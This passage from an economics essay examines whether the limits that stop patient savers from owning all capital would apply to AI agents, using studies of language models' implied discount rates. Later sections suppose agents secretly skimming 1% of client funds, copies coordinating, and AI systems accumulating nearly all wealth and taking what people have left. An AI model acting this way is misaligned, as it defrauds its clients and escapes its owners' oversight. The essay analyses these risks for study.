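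A flat tax on consumption avoids some of these problems. If the rate never changes, the tax takes the same fraction of spending now and later, so it doesn't discourage saving. In an addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would cause no inefficiency in a linear economy if the government paid out the proceeds in equal amounts. The most patient would still come to own all the capital. But if the tax took 20% of all spending, a less patient half of the population that owned nothing would still receive 10% of consumption. The tax would have to take 76% of spending to give them the 38% they have in Becker's model.

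### Rules about spending

Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. In a linear economy with a γ of 1, this limits the advantage of patience. If everyone had to spend at least 3% of their wealth a year, the wealth of an owner with a discount rate of 2% would grow no faster than that of an owner with a rate of 3%. Both would keep their shares indefinitely, even without wages, as long as they earned the same return.

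Mowshowitz objects that nobody could define spending properly and that the rule would encourage enormous waste. Trammell and Patel themselves note that owners might "spend" on things that resemble investment, such as research. An owner could also give money to a more patient relative, unless the rule didn't count gifts as spending.

The opposite rule, a maximum spending rate, would stop people without wages from using up the capital that they and their descendants live on. Trammell and Patel say it might be necessary if governments didn't redistribute in other ways. It is similar to the rule of the pension fund described earlier, which never pays out its principal.

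A fund that paid out all its returns, however, would stay the same size while the economy grew. To keep its share of wealth, it would have to reinvest enough to grow as fast as the fortunes of the most patient owners. If those owners spend 2% of their wealth each year, a fund that earned the same return could pay out no more than 2%. The same limit applies to a public fund that invests on behalf of everyone. If voters insisted on a payout of 4%, the fund would halve in size relative to those fortunes every 35 years.

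## Which of these limits would bind competing AI agents

Spending rules assume that people decide how quickly to spend their capital. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as trading or paying bills with little supervision, could make many of these decisions instead. Whether the earlier limits on dominance still work would then depend partly on whose money the agents manage.

When an agent invests for a human owner, the owner's patience matters because the owner decides how much to withdraw. If a fund earns 5% and its owner spends 3% of it each year, the fund grows by 2%, however patient the agent is. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, similarly distinguishes the patience that a prompt gives an agent from what the person it acts for loses by waiting. The two can differ greatly, since a round of bargaining takes seconds but the deal may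 then wait for human approval.

An agent may also control wealth to pursue its own goals, whether a developer gave it those goals or they emerged in training. Its own patience then matters, and its consumption is whatever it uses up in pursuing them, such as computing power. When many agents of either kind compete, their skill and luck matter too.

### What agents can hold, earn and borrow in 2026

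According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), AI agents can already move money, but they can't be held responsible under existing US law for what they do with it. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) sees this gap between power and responsibility as the main problem with agents' wallets. A person or company legally owns whatever an agent holds or earns.

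Businesses give agents permission to spend. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company, offers a business account that agents can use within set limits. Banks are more cautious about agents they don't run. Four of the largest American banks let these agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

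Agents can't borrow on their own credit, because lenders can't sue them. Lenders have to lend instead to the person or company that operates the agent. An agent with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can borrow from automated lending programs, but these usually require collateral worth more than the loan. The agent's net wealth therefore stays above zero, as it does under Becker's borrowing limit.

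Some people want to keep AI agents from ever owning property. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law confirming that AI can't be a person or a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against legal personhood for AI, including in the form of "machine corporations", and recommend that natural persons stay in control. Even without personhood, an agent could control wealth for a long time by running a company or trust whose human directors approved whatever it proposed.

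### How patient language models are

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 language models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. They repeated each question 20 times and calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. Giving the user a name hardly changed the answers. In a test with six models and 36 names, differences between models explained 98% of the variation.

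These rates may not measure patience. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5% should prefer $106 in a year to $100 now, even if they want to spend the money today, because they can borrow $100 and repay the loan from the $106. A model that applies this reasoning might use a typical market rate.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied the saving advice given by the model GPT-5.2. The researchers had 1,000 American adults write requests for financial advice, adapted these to the finances of simulated people, and sent them to the model. They worked out what would happen to people who followed the advice every year. The advice led to so much saving that the best-fitting discount factor was 1.034, which means giving future wellbeing more weight than present wellbeing. A detailed prompt written by the researchers lowered it to 0.990. The researchers suggest that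 the model may set high targets because people tend to save less than they are told to.

| Model | Task | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $100 now or more later | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | $100 now or more later | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | $100 now or more later | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $100 now or more later | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $100 now or more later | 11.4% |
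| GPT-5.2 | Saving advice, ordinary prompts | −3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Saving advice, detailed prompt | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Saving advice, ordinary prompts | −3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Saving advice, ordinary prompts | −5.1% |

Related models can show very different levels of patience in the two tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the least patient models when choosing between sums of money, while Gemini 3 Flash gave the most patient saving advice.

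Other experiments suggest that many models have no stable discount rate. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 ranked options by date first and by amount second. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't respond to delays and rewards as any normal discounting would predict.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave small models a standard questionnaire about money and delay. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. On the questionnaire's scale, a typical person values a dollar received in a year at about 17 cents, and the models value it at 39 to 63 cents. Even the models look far more impatient than any household in the earlier examples, which suggests that such questionnaires measure something other than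 the discount rate behind long-term saving.

They also offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and up to $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Leading models chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time, but the small model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time.

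### Whether stated choices predict conduct

A model's stated preferences may be a poor predictor of how it would act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is close to chance. When the models were simply urged to work hard, the resulting texts won 76.8% of comparisons.

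*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in games with predictions based on their answers to questions. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves, which suggests that it would be hard to predict how an agent would manage its own wealth.

There is also evidence that models' preferences affect what they do. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models had clear preferences, such as avoiding long, tedious tasks, and more capable models chose more consistently. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, how long models kept working depended on who would receive the money.

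None of these four studies tested patience, but their mixed results are a reason not to assume that an agent that prefers $106 next year to $100 today would also preserve a fortune for a century.

### What each limit rests on

| Limit | What it rests on | Agents investing for people | Agents with their own wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing limit | A wage that nobody can sell in advance | Protects owners who still earn wages | Weak, because copies compete for the work |
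| Uninsurable risk | Unsteady income and a strong dislike of bad years | Protects owners who still earn wages | Depends on the agent's goals |
| Death | Newcomers with something to sell | Works as before | Weak, because new agents bring little |
| Division among heirs | Estates passing to less patient people | Works as before | Absent unless successors differ |
| Rising impatience | A discount rate that rises with consumption | Depends on the owner | Only by design |
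| Restraint by large savers | A few large owners and falling returns | Absent if accounts act separately | Possible if copies act together |
| Errors of belief | Disagreement, and a way to bet on it | Fades if all owners get the same advice | Favours the best forecasters |

An agent can earn something like a wage by selling its work, but its copies can sell the same work. Suppose a copy costs $5 an hour to run. If the agent charges $6, somebody can start another copy and charge $5.50. The price falls to about $5, which covers only the computing. An agent without capital therefore has almost nothing left to consume or save. It could charge more for skills that nobody else could copy, though the extra money would usually go to the company that owned the model.

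Agents might also be able to commit to repaying debt for longer than people can. People cannot bind their great-grandchildren to repay a loan, but a developer could build repayment into an agent's software, and its copies could keep paying for centuries. If the law allowed agents to borrow on these terms, the economy would move closer to complete markets, in which impatient agents eventually lose even their wages to creditors.

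People save against income risk because they dislike bad years, and an AI agent might not share that dislike. If it wanted to produce as much of something as possible, and valued the millionth unit as highly as the first, its γ would be zero. It would then need a reserve only to pay its running costs. Copies of an agent could also share their losses, which would give them insurance that most human workers can't buy.

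Dividing wealth among copies with the same goals would leave the group as rich as before, as it does among equally patient heirs.

There is no general reason to expect an agent to become less patient as it gets richer, and current models' advice doesn't follow that pattern. Choukhmane and colleagues found that over 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended for people aged 65 or over were at most 4% of their assets. An agent that always spent 4% of its assets would save like a household with a discount rate of 4% and a γ of 1, however rich it became.

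A developer could still give an agent a goal that a finite sum would satisfy, such as maintaining one building. The agent would stop accumulating wealth once it had that sum, like the thrifty families that reach bliss in Ramsey's paper. But if other agents had unlimited goals, they would keep accumulating and come to own most of the wealth.

### Replacement by a new model

Companies often replace their AI models. If an agent manages a person's money, replacing it is like changing fund managers, because the money still belongs to that person. If the agent owns the money itself, replacing it could be more like the death of an owner.

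*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) multiplies an agent's discount factor by its chance of surviving each step. Suppose an agent has a yearly discount factor of 0.99 and a 20% chance of being replaced each year, and cares only about what it achieves itself. Its effective discount factor is 0.79, which corresponds to a discount rate of 26%, so it would soon spend its fortune. If it cared only that somebody achieved its goal, it would leave everything to a successor with the same goal and save as if it could never be replaced.

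An agent's patience over a year also depends on how often it makes decisions. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 per decision that makes 1,000 decisions a year has a yearly discount rate of about 170%, so it is impatient even though it discounts little at each step.

For an AI agent, a successor with different goals is like a spendthrift heir. Results from Fish and colleagues show how much the implied rate can change from one model to the next. For Google's leading models, it fell from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For Anthropic's Sonnet models, it fell from 11.4% to 6.9% and then 6.8%.

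Rapid, random changes of this kind would protect less patient agents much better than human inheritance does. Suppose half of all agents have a discount rate of 2% and half have 3%, all have a γ of 1, and none earns a wage. If each agent is replaced after two years on average and its successor's patience is random, the earlier formula for heirs gives the patient half 50.5% of the wealth. For human owners with a 2% yearly chance of death, that share was 62%. But if successors copy their predecessor's patience 99% of the time, the patient half owns 81%.

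New agents would also arrive far more often than human newcomers do, but they would have no capital and could not earn high wages, so they would do little to reduce existing owners' share of total wealth.

### Commitment to patience

A founder can try to keep an agent's patience from changing by writing a spending rule into its instructions, as in a trust deed. Current models follow exact rules of this kind well. When Fish and colleagues told 15 models to apply a particular interest rate, the models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. Vaguer instructions have worked less well. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and only two adjusted their choices strongly in the instructed direction. The same two models also favoured later rewards when told to act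 as an AI.

An agent might also fail to stick to its own plans. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models compare $1,000 now with various sums paid up to five years later, and found that larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter might discount the coming year at 10% but a year a decade from now at 5%. When the decade has passed, it discounts that year at 10% and wants to spend more than it had planned. A binding spending rule would make such an agent accumulate wealth faster.

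The rule lasts only as long as nobody can change the instructions or the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered a small model's internal activity while it ran, which multiplied its odds of favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Anyone with the same access could make an agent less patient. A lasting commitment would therefore have to bind the developer and the founder as well as the agent.

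### How competition would sort agents

Agents with the same discount rate, γ and returns don't eliminate one another. If one starts ten times as rich as another, it stays ten times as rich. Small differences in patience would take a very long time to matter.

Suppose the 16 models in *EconEvals* each managed an equal fortune for themselves, with a γ of 1 and their measured interest rates as discount rates. Under the patience ratio formula, GPT-5 mini, the most patient model, would own 24% of the total after a century. It would need about 4,600 years to reach 99%, because the next model's rate is only 0.1 percentage points higher. The three most patient models, all from OpenAI, would together own 62% after a century, up from 19% at the start.

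Other advantages can work much faster. The next table compares two agents that start with equal wealth, and it ignores luck. The rows on risk assume that both agents spend the same fixed fraction of their wealth and that the reward per unit of risk is 0.3.

| Advantage over the other agent | Extra growth a year | Time to own 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate one point lower, γ of 5.3 | 0.2 points | 2,400 years |
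| Discount rate one point lower, γ of 1 | 1 point | 460 years |
| Discount rate one point lower, γ of 0.1 | 10 points | 46 years |
| Kelly risk instead of half as much | 1.1 points | 410 years |
| Kelly risk instead of twice as much | 4.5 points | 100 years |
| Error of belief of 0.1 instead of 0.5, γ of 1 | 12 points | 38 years |

Choukhmane and colleagues estimated a γ of 5.3 from GPT-5.2's advice. An agent that wanted as many resources as possible would have a γ close to zero, so it would respond very strongly to any gap between the return and its discount rate. Differences in patience could then determine within decades who owned the economy, which makes agents with unlimited goals especially dangerous to less patient owners.

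Differences in risk-taking could make some agents richer than others even if all were equally patient. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Buchanan and Foster in which every model tested was averse to economic risk, but to very different degrees. Those that came closest to the Kelly rule would tend to become wealthier than the rest.

Accuracy matters most while agents disagree. If they all reached the same conclusions, starting wealth and luck would matter more. Agents that win early might also keep their lead more easily than human companies do, because they can manage a larger business by running more copies of themselves. Trammell and Patel add that founders of new companies now create fortunes that compete with old ones. They expect this source of turnover to disappear if AI systems found the companies, because the founders would themselves be capital that people own and pass down.

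### Copies that save as one

Many small agents, like other price takers, would have no reason to save less to keep returns high. They might even save more to secure a larger share of future AI labour, as in the savings race described earlier.

Copies of one model might each predict that the others would reason as it did, so a million small accounts could act as one large saver. This could let less patient owners keep some capital. Suppose the copies form separate groups, each saving as one, with a discount rate of 6.4%, while everyone else has a rate of 7.4%. Under the earlier condition for fixed plans, with a capital share of 36%, less patient owners keep some capital as long as there are at most seven patient groups. With a capital share of 90%, they keep some only if there is a single patient group, and at 95% even a single group ends up with all the capital.

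It is unclear whether agents would coordinate to hold back saving. *EconEvals* tests whether agents selling competing products keep prices high together, but only on a small scale, and Fish and colleagues call the results preliminary. Holding back saving would also be harder to sustain than high prices, since it might take decades to pay off. Agents investing for different people would have to act against each client's individual interest, and a client who noticed could move to an agent that didn't hold back.

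### Whether people would keep their capital

Trammell and Patel expect people to keep owning the capital, with AI systems as their property and advisers. They think AI could help small investors by making it easier to value private companies or pool small savings, but they doubt it would entirely close the gap in returns between rich and poor.

AI agents could gain most of the wealth by knowing more than people if people traded for themselves. Suppose people trade with an error of belief of 0.5, against agents with an error of 0.1. If both have a γ of 1 and the same discount rate, people's share of wealth falls from 99% to 1% in about 77 years. People can avoid most of this loss by buying an index fund or hiring an agent. A hired agent uses its knowledge to earn money for its client, so superior knowledge alone doesn't make the agent rich.

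AI agents could become rich from fees if they were allowed to keep them. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and agents own 1%. Everyone's capital earns 5% a year. People spend 3% of their wealth each year and pay another 1% to agents, while the agents save all their fees and spend only 1% of their own wealth. The agents would own half of all wealth after 45 years. Without the fees, it would take them 230 years to reach half through lower spending alone.

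Competition would push agents' fees down towards the cost of computing, unless one agent was much better than the rest. If the law still prevented agents from owning anything, the fees would go to the shareholders of AI companies. Wealth would become more concentrated, but people would still own it.

Legal ownership is worth less if owners can't tell what their agents are doing. Suppose an agent secretly takes 1% of a fund each year, and the fund's returns vary by 20% a year. An owner who looked only at the returns would need about 1,500 years of data to detect the loss by the usual statistical standard. If the fund was supposed to track an index and normally strayed from it by only 2% a year, 15 years would be enough. People who let agents invest freely would therefore need to check the agents' actions as well as their returns.

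A ban on AI ownership might not last either. Agents that can't own property or sign contracts are awkward to do business with, so companies would have a reason to press for change. Some writers also favour property rights for AI systems because ownership would give them a stake in upholding the law. Wang and colleagues mention a related idea, that people and AI could trade on the basis of models' preferences.

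Such rights might make conflict less likely while people still owned most of the capital and AI systems needed their cooperation. They would also remove the main barrier to AI dominance, because most of the economic limits that protect less patient people from more patient ones would not apply to agents with unlimited goals. Once AI systems owned nearly everything, they could respect each other's property and still take what people had left, as powerful groups have often done to wealthy minorities.
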